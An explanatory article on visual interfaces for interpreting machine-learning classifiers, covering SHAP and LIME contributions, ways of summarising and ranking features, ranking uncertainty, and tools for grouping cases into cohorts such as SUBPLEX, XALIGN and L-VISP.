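# Visual interfaces for interpreting machine-learning classifiers, from overall feature contributions to groups and single cases

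## What these interfaces show, and the concepts needed to read them

A classifier is a model that assigns each case to one of several classes, such as spam or not spam for an email, or high or low risk for a patient. Visual interfaces for interpreting classifiers are interactive displays that help people work out why a model assigns cases as it does. Many have three levels. An overview ranks the features (the inputs the classifier uses, such as a patient's age or a word in an email) by how much they contribute over the whole dataset. A middle level shows how contributions and outcomes vary within cohorts, groups of cases that an analyst studies together. The lowest level shows single cases, also called instances. These interfaces belong to visual analytics, a field that combines computation with interactive charts to help people reason about data too large or complicated to read directly.

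An analyst who opens such an interface often knows the classifier's accuracy (the share of cases it gets right) but not why it errs. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It was right on 94% of the messages held back from training, but on only 57.3% of 1,638 web pages about the same subjects, not much better than a coin toss. The classifier relied on words like "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the Atheism class.

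An analyst using all three levels would probably find "Posting" high in the overview's ranking, which is odd for a classifier of religious topics. The messages containing the word would fall almost entirely in one class. Opening a few of them would show that the word is in the header, not in anything the sender wrote. Ribeiro and colleagues spotted this fault at the level of single cases, by explaining one message.

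### Scores, thresholds and the confusion matrix

Most classifiers produce a score for each class, often a number between 0 and 1 that people read as a probability. A threshold then turns the score into a class. With a threshold of 0.5, a score of 0.6 for "high risk" makes the prediction "high risk". When there are only two classes, the one of interest is called the positive class and the other the negative class. A true positive is a positive case that the classifier labels positive, and a false positive is a negative case that it labels positive. A false negative is a positive case that it labels negative, and a true negative is a negative case that it labels negative.

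A confusion matrix is a table that counts instances by their true class and the class the model predicted. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on 1994 US census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. On 16,281 new people its accuracy was 86.3%. Patel's other figures for the model imply roughly this matrix:

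| | Predicted over $50,000 | Predicted $50,000 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Earned over $50,000 | 2,280 (true positives) | 1,570 (false negatives) |
| Earned $50,000 or less | 670 (false positives) | 11,770 (true negatives) |

An accuracy of 86% is only about ten percentage points better than labeling everyone as earning $50,000 or less, since about 76% of these people did. The matrix also shows that the model misses about four in ten of the high earners and wrongly flags about one in twenty of the others. A lower threshold would catch more high earners but also produce more false positives. *Using Visual Analytics to Interpret Predictive Machine Learning Models* (Krause, Perer and Bertini, 2016) shows this trade-off with a curve of the true and false positive rates as the threshold falls, alongside the actual counts.

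Recent tools still start from the same table. SAEfarer, the subject of *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), has an Overview tab with a confusion matrix and a histogram of how often features are active, and two further tabs for the features themselves. Its features are concepts that a sparse autoencoder extracts from a text classifier. (A sparse autoencoder is a small network that re-expresses a model's internal activity as many features, of which few are active at once.)

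### How SHAP and LIME arrive at a contribution

A confusion matrix locates the errors but gives no reasons for them. For reasons, these interfaces rely on contributions. A contribution, or attribution, is a signed number for how far one feature moved the classifier's score for one case. Take a lender's classifier that scores applicants for their risk of default. The average score is 0.30, and this average serves as the baseline. One applicant scores 0.60, and the contributions account for the difference:

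0.30 (baseline) + 0.25 (missed payments) − 0.10 (long employment) + 0.15 (large loan) = 0.60

A waterfall chart draws this sum as a row of bars, each starting where the last one ended. *XplainAct* (Zhang, Hegde and Mueller, 2025) uses one for US counties, where the model predicts a vote margin instead of a class. For Webb County in Texas, the chart starts from the national average margin of 32.01. The bar for the county's 95% minority population subtracts 72.48, enough by itself to move the prediction from one party's side to the other's. A bar in an overview instead summarizes the contributions from many cases, which can be done in several ways.

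SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Start from the baseline, reveal the case's features one at a time, and note how much the expected score changes at each step. The size of a step can depend on which features came before it, so SHAP averages over every possible order. Lundberg and Lee have a toy example that anyone can work by hand. A sickness score is 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. Take a patient with both symptoms, and a baseline of 0. If the fever comes first it adds 5, and the cough then takes away 3. If the cough comes first, the numbers swap. Each symptom's average is (5 − 3) / 2 = +1, and the two contributions add up to the score of 2. In general, for *d* features,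 with v(S) standing for the expected score when only the features in the set S are known, the contribution of feature *i* is

φᵢ = Σ over all sets S without *i* of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with *i*) − v(S) ]

Lundberg and Lee proved that no other additive method has all three of these properties: the contributions sum exactly to the score, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's contribution never shrinks when a change to the model increases that feature's effect. Calculating the contributions exactly takes a lot of computation. Patel's twelve census features already have 4,096 subsets, so software such as KernelSHAP, which works with any model, samples the subsets and fills in the "unknown" features with values from a set of background cases.

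LIME, the method Ribeiro and colleagues proposed, makes thousands of altered copies of the case, for a text by deleting words at random, and runs the classifier on each. It then fits a linear model to the resulting scores, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original and, for text, keeping only a limited number of words. The model's coefficients are the explanation. A linear model can describe the classifier poorly even close to the case. In Patel's tests it typically accounted for a little over half of the variation in the scores (a median R² of 0.545). Ribeiro and colleagues suggested showing users an estimate of this fit, and an interface with LIME bars ought to do so.

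SHAP and LIME need not agree. SHAP divides up the whole gap between the score and the baseline, while LIME's coefficients describe a local trend and need not add up to that gap. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's rule-of-thumb settings do not reproduce SHAP's values. Both methods also usually rely on random sampling, so their results can vary between runs. When Patel re-ran them on unchanged cases, age's share of all contributions varied about five times as much with LIME as with KernelSHAP.

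For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-one had often met conflicting explanations of the same prediction, and 24 thought the raw numbers from different methods were not directly comparable. The data scientists instead looked at which features came top, in what order and with what sign. Krishna and colleagues also measured agreement among six methods and found that it varied greatly with the data. On a classifier of news topics, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of their top 11 words. On images, the rankings from LIME and KernelSHAP had a correlation of 0.90.

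So two methods may disagree because they measure different things. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, advise checking first that both methods explain the same output using the same features, then comparing their baselines and how they handle absent features, and then measuring the sampling error. They consider a disagreement substantive only if it remains after these checks.

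### What a contribution does not establish

A contribution describes the model, so the +0.25 for missed payments is a fact about the classifier's score. It is not evidence that missing payments causes people to default, and it does not imply that the applicant's score would fall by 0.25 if the missed payments were removed from the record. Sarpong and Commey report such causal readings in published applied papers. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) explains that standard models merely exploit associations. The newsgroup classifier, for example, used the word "posting" because it was associated with atheism in one set of messages.

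Writers can easily slip from describing a model to making claims about the world. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024), a critique of business research, traces this to wording: writers start with the predicted outcome and end up making claims about the outcome itself. XplainAct's own case study seems to do this. An imagined campaign worker sees that a low share of elderly residents pushes Webb County's prediction towards Party B, and Zhang and colleagues take this to suggest that the county may have an unusual age-related voting pattern. The bar supports a claim about the prediction, but a claim about how older residents vote would need data on their votes.

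The contributions also depend on the baseline. The lender's applicant scores 0.30 above the average applicant, so the contributions add up to +0.30. If the baseline were instead the average score of refused applicants, say 0.70, the same applicant would be 0.10 below it, and the contributions would add up to −0.10. Both answers are correct, but they compare the applicant with different people. Sarpong and Commey cite work on another attribution method, Integrated Gradients, where switching from an all-zero baseline to an average one could flip the sign for most features. They do not consider this a fault as long as the analyst states the baseline. That seems right, and it is a good reason to print the baseline next to the bars.

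Correlated features are harder to deal with. Suppose two features always take the same value and the classifier uses only one of them. Whether the unused one gets any credit depends on what "not knowing" a feature means:

- The marginal (or interventional) approach fills in an unknown feature with values from other cases, whatever the known features are. The unused feature gets nothing.
- The conditional (or observational) approach fills in only values that fit the known features. Knowing the unused feature then gives away the used one, and each gets half the credit.

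The two approaches give the same results when features are uncorrelated. When features are correlated, each approach has a drawback, as *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) shows with a two-feature linear model. The conditional approach can credit a feature that has no effect on the model's output. The marginal approach runs the model on combinations that hardly exist in the data, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of employment, so the model has to extrapolate.

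Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP in the conditional way, but suggested assuming that features are independent to simplify the computation, which produces the marginal version instead. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) argues that the marginal version is the right quantity and that the original definition was a mistake. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) favours marginal values for a loan applicant who wants to know why the model made its prediction, and conditional values for a biologist who wants to discover which genes matter. The marginal version is usually the better default for interpreting a classifier, because the question is about the model.

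Even routine data preparation can change feature contributions. Patel kept the census classifier fixed and replaced exact ages with the midpoints of 3, 5 or 10 bins. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of the 120 people in the test. But the SHAP contribution of age moved well beyond run-to-run noise, while the class stayed the same, for 45% to 94% of them, depending on the binning. The top three features typically did not change. This test covered one feature in one model, but it suggests that an analyst can rely more on which features contribute most than on the exact length of each bar.

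### Why people look at charts, and which people

A single metric is sometimes enough. Krause and colleagues accept that many systems, such as chess programs, need no human interpretation, and warn that interpretation is laborious and error-prone. *Visual Analytics For Machine Learning* (Wang, Liu and Zhang, 2023), a survey of 143 papers from 2016 to 2022, groups the field's aims under understanding, diagnosing and refining models. Charts are worth the effort mainly when the person looking at them knows something that the metric leaves out.

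Krause and colleagues used a partial dependence plot to examine how glucose affected the predictions of a model that estimates disease risk from health records. They set every patient's glucose to the same value, averaged the predicted risks, and repeated this across the range of values. Risk should have risen with glucose, but the curve dipped at the average value. A histogram underneath showed that most patients had exactly that value, because the data preparation had filled in missing results with the average. They could not have traced this problem to glucose from an accuracy figure.

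Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether explanations expose this kind of fault. They deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, then showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible feature. After seeing which parts of each image drove the prediction, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The fault was glaring and the students had all taken a machine-learning course, so the effect could well be weaker with subtler faults or other users.

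Users of these interfaces are roughly either model developers or domain experts. A developer wants to know where the model fails and how two versions differ, and can respond by changing the data, the features or the threshold. A domain expert, such as a doctor or a public health official, knows how glucose relates to disease but may never have seen a confusion matrix. Ribeiro and colleagues expect practitioners to cope with small Bayesian networks (diagrams of how variables depend on one another) and lay people to prefer a short list of weighted features. People without machine-learning training can do useful work with such a list. In another of their experiments, crowd workers marked words that the newsgroup classifier should ignore, spending an average of 3.6 minutes a round, and the retrained classifiers did better on the web pages.

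Domain experts also have their own ways of finding a case. Zhang and colleagues designed XplainAct with public health experts from the US National Institutes of Health. It starts with a map, where users can pick out a county they already know.

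## Showing which features contribute overall

An overview has room for perhaps ten features. SHAP's *bar plot* shows ten bars by default, according to the software's documentation, and the data scientists Krishna and colleagues interviewed typically looked at the top five to ten features. To choose and order the features, the interface has to reduce each feature's contributions, one per case, to a single number called the aggregate contribution. The usual ways of calculating this number can rank the same features quite differently.

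### Choosing the summary

Write φᵢⱼ for the contribution of feature *j* in case *i*, and *n* for the number of cases. Four common summaries of feature *j* are:

- signed mean = (1/n) Σᵢ φᵢⱼ
- mean absolute contribution = (1/n) Σᵢ |φᵢⱼ|
- maximum = the largest |φᵢⱼ| in any case
- top-k share = the share of cases in which |φᵢⱼ| is among the *k* largest

Suppose a classifier has three features and an analyst explains its predictions for 100 cases. The contributions are in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a probability p. Feature A contributes +0.20 in half the cases and −0.20 in the other half. Feature B contributes +0.05 in every case. Feature C contributes +0.90 in four cases and nothing in the other 96.

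| Summary | A | B | C | Order | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed mean | 0 | +0.05 | +0.036 | B, C, A | Which features push these cases above the baseline on balance? |
| Mean absolute | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.036 | A, B, C | Which features move the score most on average, in either direction? |
| Maximum | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.90 | C, A, B | Which features can matter a great deal to at least one case? |
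| Top-1 share | 96% | 0% | 4% | A, C, B | Which feature most often heads the explanation of a single case? |
| Top-2 share | 100% | 96% | 4% | A, B, C | Which features would most often appear in a two-item explanation? |

The mean absolute contribution is the usual choice. *Decoding Extrahepatic Targeting of Lipid Nanoparticles with Interpretable Machine Learning* (2026), for example, uses it to rank features for three classifiers on held-out cases. This measure is a sensible default for finding out what a classifier relies on, but it combines how strongly a feature acts with how often it acts, so a feature that contributed 0.036 in every case would tie with C.

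*CIMLA* (2023), which describes a method for comparing causal networks, instead uses the root mean square, the square root of the average squared contribution. In a linear model with independent, standardized features, this equals the absolute value of each feature's coefficient. Squaring also gives more weight to large contributions, so C rises to 0.18, just below A at 0.20 and well above B at 0.05.

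The signed mean is useful for describing how one group differs from a reference population, but it is a poor way to rank features across a whole dataset. SHAP contributions add up to the gap between a case's score and the baseline, so the three signed means add up to the average gap, which is 0.086. The 100 cases therefore score slightly higher on average than the cases used to compute the baseline. If the baseline had been computed from the same 100 cases, the signed means would have summed to zero. In a linear model with independent features, each signed mean would then have been zero, however heavily the model used that feature.

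The maximum depends on one case, which may be a data-entry error or a noisy estimate. A high percentile is steadier. C's 99th percentile is still 0.90, although its 95th is zero. The top-*k* share depends heavily on *k*. B never ranks first, but it is in the top two in 96 cases because C contributes nothing in those cases.

The apparent size of a feature's contribution also depends on the unit. Adding 0.90 to the log-odds raises a 10% risk to about 21%, but a 99% risk only to 99.6%. Using a million simulated cases, *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) found that the relative importance of features could change depending on whether the contributions explained log-odds, probabilities or final yes/no decisions. An overview should therefore label its axis with the unit and the class.

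### Bars, beeswarms and dependence plots

Ranked bar charts are the quickest to read. They show the order of the features and the rough ratios between their contributions, but bars of mean absolute contributions don't show the direction or shape of a feature's effect. A feature that contributed +0.20 in half the cases and −0.20 in the other half would have the same bar as one that contributed +0.20 in every case.

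Bar charts can also exaggerate small contributions. In the user study in *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023), SHAP's charts stretched the scale, so features with small contributions still got long bars. Participants who criticized the charts said the inconsistent scaling had misled them. An overview that rescales whenever the analyst switches class or cohort can cause the same mistake, and a fixed axis avoids it.

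SHAP's *beeswarm plot* replaces each bar with a row of dots, one per case. Each dot's position shows the feature's contribution in that case, and its color shows the feature's value. Dots that land in the same place are stacked. A would appear as two piles at −0.20 and +0.20, B as one pile at +0.05, and C as a big pile at zero with four dots far to the right. If one of A's piles contains only high values and the other only low values, the sign of A's contribution depends on A's own value. If both piles have mixed colors, the sign probably depends on another feature.

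Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, put the two charts side by side for a model of the risk of death, trained on 14,407 people and 79 features. In the beeswarm, many medical tests that ranked low overall had long tails to the right, because abnormal results greatly raised the predicted risk for a few people. There were no matching tails to the left, so no rare result lowered the predicted risk much.

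A beeswarm makes it hard to follow one person from row to row, or to find the exact value at which an effect begins. Overlapping dots also become a problem as the data grow. SHAP's software sorts the rows by mean absolute contribution unless the analyst chooses the maximum, so the plot can omit a feature like C before anyone sees its tail.

A dependence plot shows one feature in detail, with the feature's value on the horizontal axis, its contribution on the vertical axis, and again a dot for each case. In the mortality model, it showed where rising systolic blood pressure began to add risk. It also showed that a reading of 180 mmHg added different amounts of risk for different people, with more for those whose high blood pressure began early in life. The partial dependence curve that Krause and colleagues used for glucose would average out this variation.

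Vertical spread among the dots in a dependence plot is a sign of an interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on another. The plot doesn't identify the other feature, so the analyst has to try coloring the dots by likely candidates. The plot should also include a histogram like the one Krause and colleagues drew under their curve, because a sharp bend may rest on very few cases. Since each feature needs its own plot, dependence plots work better as a detail view opened from a feature's bar than as the overview itself.

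### Heatmaps and disagreeing methods

A heatmap can fit a coarse dependence plot for every feature on one screen. *XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) lists features down the side and divides each feature's values into bins from left to right. A cell's color shows the feature's mean signed contribution across the cases in that bin, with red for contributions towards the chosen class and blue for those away from it. *XALIGN* places three such heatmaps side by side for the same random forest, one each for LIME, KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP (a fast version of SHAP for tree models). Squares on the cells show how many of the forest's if-then rules use those values and lead to the chosen class.

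If the sign of A's contribution depends on A's value, the heatmap separates the two halves into a red cell and a blue one. But each cell is still a signed mean, so opposite contributions within a bin cancel out, and the blood-pressure interaction would not be visible. Neither the colors nor the squares show how many cases a cell contains. A heatmap should show this number, perhaps by fading cells with few cases.

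Kathirgamanathan and colleagues tried XALIGN on the German Credit dataset, which has 1,000 loan applicants and 20 attributes. The forest classified about 76% of 300 test applicants correctly. All three methods and the rules associated savings below 100 Deutsche Marks with bad credit risk. They were also broadly consistent in linking long loans and large amounts to higher risk. For "other installment plans", the three methods gave consistent results, but the rules showed the opposite effect.

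The effect of age was less clear. All three methods showed youth raising the risk. TreeSHAP and LIME also showed several middle and older age ranges lowering it, while KernelSHAP's values there were close to zero. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues suggest that age has a weaker effect than loan length and amount, or one that depends more on the method. The difference could also come from the methods' settings. TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP both estimate Shapley values, but by default TreeSHAP handles unknown features by following the branches of the trees, while KernelSHAP samples from background cases. The checks that Sarpong and Commey recommend, on the output, the baseline and the sampling error, should come before any conclusion about age.

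The rule counts also need careful interpretation because they measure something different from contributions, and the two may differ without either being wrong. In a second case study, on weather data, the minimum height of a cloud event appeared in many rules for all three classes while its colors stayed pale. Trees often split on this feature, including in deep splits that few cases reach, but it rarely changed the prediction much.

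Two visualization experts and one meteorological data expert evaluated XALIGN, each in a single think-aloud session with the weather data. All three agreed that they could identify the features driving a prediction and that the tool would help them avoid over-trusting a model. Only one agreed that they understood why the model made its prediction, and the other two were unsure. The meteorological expert had more trouble relating the rules to the contributions. The study had no comparison interface and no reported score for correct answers, so the result on over-trust is the participants' opinion, not a measured effect. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues present the study as preliminary.

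XALIGN leaves analysts to judge agreement by eye, but an interface could easily print a number as well. One measure from Krishna and colleagues is feature agreement, the share of the top *k* features that two explanations have in common:

feature agreement = |top-k of method 1 ∩ top-k of method 2| / k

Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, compared overall feature rankings from SHAP and LIME for a model of loan defaults. Feature agreement in the top ten was 0.80. The order matched much less well, with a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.43, which means roughly seven in ten pairs of features were in the same order. A correlation that high could easily arise by chance (p = 0.18). They used 100 applications for SHAP and 50 for LIME, so some of the difference may come from the samples.

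Their system averaged the two sets of scores into a consensus. That seems unwise when the orders differ this much, since averaging may produce a ranking that neither method supports. Showing the two rankings side by side is more honest, but analysts then need help deciding what to do. Krishna and colleagues gave 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favorite method, or did not know how to resolve the conflict. An interface that displays disagreement should make each method's baseline, output and sampling error easy to find.

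### Cancelled signs

When a feature's positive and negative contributions cancel out, its signed bar is near zero but its beeswarm is wide. In Pratama and Tseng's loan model, the more common sign of applicant income's contribution occurred in only 53% of cases. This is unsurprising, because a high income should lower the risk and a low income should raise it. An overview that used a single arrow to show the direction of income's effect would be wrong for nearly half the applicants.

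Their system passed the main contributions for each applicant to a language model, which wrote the explanation. In one case they audited, the explanation described three factors as raising the risk when their contributions lowered it. Pratama and Tseng link the error to these unstable signs, which are a good reason not to assume that a feature's direction in the overview holds for a single case.

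The simplest remedy is to draw two bars per feature, one averaging the positive contributions over all cases and the other the negative ones. Feature A gets bars of +0.10 and −0.10. The two values add up to the signed mean, and the bars' combined length is the mean absolute contribution. *φ-Table* (2025) proposes adding the coefficients of a simpler statistical model, with their uncertainty. This model is fitted to the classifier's output using the top features by mean absolute contribution. The coefficients work for features with a roughly straight-line effect, but a dependence plot is better for a feature that raises the score at both extremes.

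Effects can even cancel within a single contribution. A SHAP value combines a feature's own effect with its share of any interactions. If the feature alone adds 0.30 and its share of an interaction subtracts 0.30, the contribution is zero, and no summary of contributions will show either effect. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) suggests taking the absolute value of each part before adding them. Lundberg and colleagues offer SHAP interaction values, which keep the parts separate for tree models.

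### Credit split between correlated features

Suppose one factor, such as body size, would contribute 0.30 as a single feature. If the data record it twice, each copy may get 0.15 and rank below an unrelated feature with 0.20. *Explaining the Unexplained* (2024) shows that each copy adds the full amount in the half of the feature orderings where it comes before the other copy, and almost nothing in the other half. In the overview, this appears as several adjacent medium-length bars with related names.

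Dropping each feature in turn and retraining doesn't help. As *Feature Importance* (2023) explains, a feature with a perfect twin then scores zero, because the model can do without it. Grouping works better. Add the contributions of the related features within each case, and only then take absolute values and average:

group contribution = (1/n) Σᵢ |Σⱼ in group φᵢⱼ|

*Explanation of Machine Learning Models Using Shapley Additive Explanation* (2021) combines features such as weight, height and body mass index by adding their SHAP values, without retraining the model. Adding the lengths of the finished bars instead would overstate the contribution of a group whose features push the prediction in opposite directions. *Decoding Extrahepatic Targeting of Lipid Nanoparticles with Interpretable Machine Learning* merges each "value missing" indicator with the feature it belongs to.

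Software can suggest which features to group. SHAP, for example, trains small models on pairs of features to test whether one can replace the other, and brackets redundant features together in its bar chart. In census data like Patel's, only relationship and marital status were more than 50% redundant. An analyst should be able to expand a group, since its features may still matter separately.

Correlated features can also change rank when someone retrains the classifier. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that when features are collinear, no ranking can at once reflect each model faithfully, stay stable across retraining and put every feature in order. They surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable rankings in 68%. In their lending example, income and debt-to-income ratio swap first place from one random seed to the next, so a refused applicant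 would get a different official reason.

The order of features is more stable when their true effects differ more. In simulations with a correlation of 0.9, the order was nearly random when the true effects were 1.05 and 0.95, but completely stable when they were 1.10 and 0.90. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the contributions from about 25 retrained models and reporting ties.

An auditor examining the one classifier a bank uses needs that classifier's own feature ranking, because an average over 25 others describes models that nobody uses. Averaging makes sense for claims about what matters in lending, or for a model that the bank retrains every month. Grouping the two features works in both cases.

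### Rare but decisive features

Feature C has a short bar in the standard overview and would probably have none in a model with 79 features. Yet it multiplies the odds by about 2.5 for 4% of people. Sparse-autoencoder features are an extreme case, since most are active in very few texts.

SHAP's software can sort features by their maximum contribution, which brings C to the top but also moves flukes up the list. A better design might have one column for the share of cases in which a feature's contribution exceeds some threshold, and another for its average size in those cases. With a threshold below 0.05, C's row would show 4% and 0.90, and B's would show 100% and 0.05. An analyst could then sort by either column. The analyst would still have to examine the four cases to tell whether C reflects a real risk or a fault in the data. Clustering the contributions sometimes shows that such cases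 belong together.

### Bars without uncertainty

A bar chart always puts features in order, even when the data can't support a ranking. In *Confident Feature Ranking*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2023) explained a model of bike rentals using repeated samples of 50 cases. The order of "working day" and "month" depended on the sample, with one ranking appearing 69.4% of the time and the other 29.1%.

The same problem affects the comparison between B and C. If C is active in 4% of all cases, about one in five samples of 100 cases will include six or more in which C is active, and C will then overtake B. The gap between 0.05 and 0.036 is too small to support the claim that B matters more than C.

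Neuhof and Benjamini address this by giving each feature a range of ranks. They compare every pair of features across the same cases with a paired *t*-test and adjust for the number of tests. With 1 as the top rank, a feature's best possible rank is one plus the number of features that are significantly larger. Its worst possible rank is the total number of features minus the number that are significantly smaller. In the example, A would be first, while B and C would both be "second or third".

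Mortality models with 79 features have 3,081 pairs of features to compare, and *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) warns that correcting for so many comparisons greatly reduces the power to detect real differences. For an overview, it may be enough to test neighboring bars among the top ten and bracket those the test can't distinguish, as long as the test accounts for the top ten having been picked from the same data.

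These ranges reflect only the variation from choosing which cases to explain. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) lists three other sources of variation: sampling feature subsets, the background data, and model training. TreeSHAP computes the values exactly, so it avoids the variation from sampling subsets. LIME also samples randomly, and the feature rankings from two of Patel's runs on unchanged cases had a typical correlation of 0.944. Running the explanation a few times with different seeds is an easy way to check how much the results vary.

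Error bars need a plain label for the variation they cover. In the user study of *FINCH* (2025), a tool for showing how features interact, the word "uncertainty" caused confusion at first, even though every participant had a lot of machine-learning experience. One participant took it to mean the model's uncertainty about its prediction. A label such as "range over repeated samples of cases" is longer but harder to misread.

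## Grouping cases into cohorts and showing their distributions

An overview describes the average case, but a classifier may treat few cases like the average one. An interface can group cases into cohorts in four ways, and the best choice depends mainly on what the analyst already knows.

| Method | Suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Rules the analyst chooses, such as "women over 60" | A question the analyst already has, and results that other people must be able to follow | Finds only what someone thought of looking for |
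| Cells of the confusion matrix | Working out what one kind of error has in common | Needs the true classes, so it doesn't work for new cases |
| Clusters of similar contributions | Checking whether the classifier reaches the same score in several ways | The clusters have no names, and the analyst has to interpret them |
| Automatic search for groups with many errors | Data with too many features to try by hand | Turns up some groups by chance |

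### Rules the analyst chooses

For *Divisi*, Sivaraman, Li and Perer (2025) interviewed three data scientists with long experience of subgroup analysis. The interviewees valued rules because they are easy to explain to people who don't build models. All three chose their groups mainly from prior knowledge. One, working with medical records that contained thousands of diagnosis codes, kept only the codes with known disparities. This is a reasonable way to shorten the list, but it can't reveal a disparity that nobody has reported yet.

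Rules on numerical features also need cutoffs. If "high glucose" starts at 126, patients at 125 and 127 fall into different cohorts although their glucose levels are nearly the same. A quick test is to move the cutoff a little and check whether the result changes.

*L-VISP* (Floricel, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines rules with clusters in an interface for cancer research. Its data cover 937 patients with head and neck cancer, who rated symptoms such as taste problems from 0 to 10 before treatment, at its end and up to 12 months later. A neural network for sequences (an LSTM) predicts the ratings of nine symptoms at 12 months, and thresholds at 1, 3 and 5 turn these ratings into classes.

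The modelers first compared three clusters of patients, with mild, medium and severe symptoms. For all nine symptoms, the predicted ratings were too high for the severe cluster and too low for the mild one. These errors would have partly canceled out in an average over all patients. Grouping patients by their actual ratings usually makes predictions look too low for severe cases and too high for mild ones, so the grouping probably didn't produce this pattern.

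The oncologist on the L-VISP team mainly wanted to know a cohort's chances of having a symptom rated above five, and had no interest in the network's inner workings. L-VISP therefore has a separate panel where users select cohorts by rule. In one session the team selected men with medium taste problems at 12 months, whose actual and predicted ratings were consistently higher than other patients'. L-VISP draws the patients as a grid of squares ordered by severity, so nothing overlaps and each patient's position shows their relative severity. Everyone who evaluated the system was also a co-author, so their praise is weak evidence that it would help other clinics.

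### Cells of the confusion matrix

The four cells of a two-class confusion matrix already divide the cases into cohorts. With more classes, the analyst picks one class and treats all the others as negative. Alsallakh, Hanbury and colleagues did this for 10,992 handwritten digits in *Visual Methods for Analyzing Probabilistic Classification Data*. For each digit class, they drew histograms of the classifier's scores, with a color for each cell. Unlike the matrix, the histograms show how close the errors were to being correct. A missed 7 that scored 0.45 for "7" was much closer to being recognized than one that scored 0.02, but each counts as one false negative in the matrix.

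In one example, an analyst noticed many false negatives for one digit with scores between 0.1 and 0.3. Comparing them with the true negatives in the same range, the analyst found that one of the 16 features, the height of a point on the pen stroke, separated the two groups well. Reassigning the cases with middling values of this feature corrected 591 predictions and introduced 13 errors. On separate test data, the same rule corrected 141 predictions and introduced 3 errors. A similar rule for another digit corrected 136 but introduced 36 errors, and the analyst rejected it. Two machine-learning experts who saw the system advised against such patches, which could easily overfit, and preferred using the insight to improve the classifier.

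The classifier can't distinguish false negatives from true negatives with similar scores, so a feature that separates them carries information the classifier isn't using well. Comparing false negatives with true positives instead would mostly show the features the classifier already relies on.

### Clusters of similar contributions

Two applicants can get the same score for different reasons. The lender's applicant from the first section had contributions of +0.25 for missed payments, −0.10 for long employment and +0.15 for a large loan. Suppose a second applicant has +0.24, −0.08 and +0.14, and a third has 0, −0.02 and +0.32. All three score 0.60. If each list of contributions is treated as a point, the first two applicants are 0.02 apart, while the first and third are 0.31 apart. Clustering would put the first two in the same cluster and the third in a different one.

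Chan, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *SUBPLEX*, turned this idea into an interface that runs inside a Jupyter notebook, a programming environment that many data scientists use. It works like this:

1. An explanation method such as LIME computes the contributions for each case.
2. Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces the columns of contributions with a smaller number of combined columns that keep as much of the variation as possible.
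3. K-means divides the cases into *k* clusters, where the analyst chooses *k*. It assigns each case to the nearest of *k* provisional centers, moves each center to the average of its cases, and repeats until the clusters settle.
4. A projection places every case on a scatterplot, colored by cluster, with similar cases close together.
5. Bars show the mean contribution of each feature in each cluster.
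6. Overlaid histograms show how each feature's contributions vary within the clusters. SUBPLEX divides the heights by cluster size, so a cluster of 100 cases stays visible next to one of 5,000.
7. The analyst sorts the features, either by one cluster's bars or by how much the clusters' histograms differ.

The analyst can also draw a loop around some of the dots to make them a new cluster, and can export any selection to the notebook for further calculations.

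To measure how much two histograms differ, SUBPLEX uses the earth mover's distance. If one histogram is a pile of earth, the distance is the least work it takes to reshape it into the other, where work is the share of earth moved times how far it moves. Suppose that every case in cluster P has a contribution of 0 from some feature. In cluster Q, half the cases have −0.20 and half have +0.20. In cluster R, all have +0.20. Then:

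- distance(P, Q) = 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.20
- distance(P, R) = 1 × 0.20 = 0.20
- distance(Q, R) = 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.20

SUBPLEX adds up the distances for all pairs of clusters, so this feature gets 0.60. The bars would show no difference between P and Q, since both means are zero. Because the distance can't be negative, random variation always increases it, and a feature may rank higher just because one of the clusters is tiny.

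PCA is in the pipeline because k-means works badly when most columns are noise. Chan and colleagues tested this on 10,000 artificial cases. Feature A decided the class in one half of the cases and feature B in the other half, and a random forest learned this with 99.95% accuracy on test data. LIME's contributions reflected the split. The researchers then added between 1,000 and 10,000 columns of random numbers to the contributions and ran k-means with two clusters. Without PCA, the clusters matched the true halves much less well as the noise grew, and the calculation slowed down. Applying PCA first reduced this loss of accuracy and made the calculation much faster. The test was otherwise easy, because there were exactly two groups and the researchers had set *k* to two.

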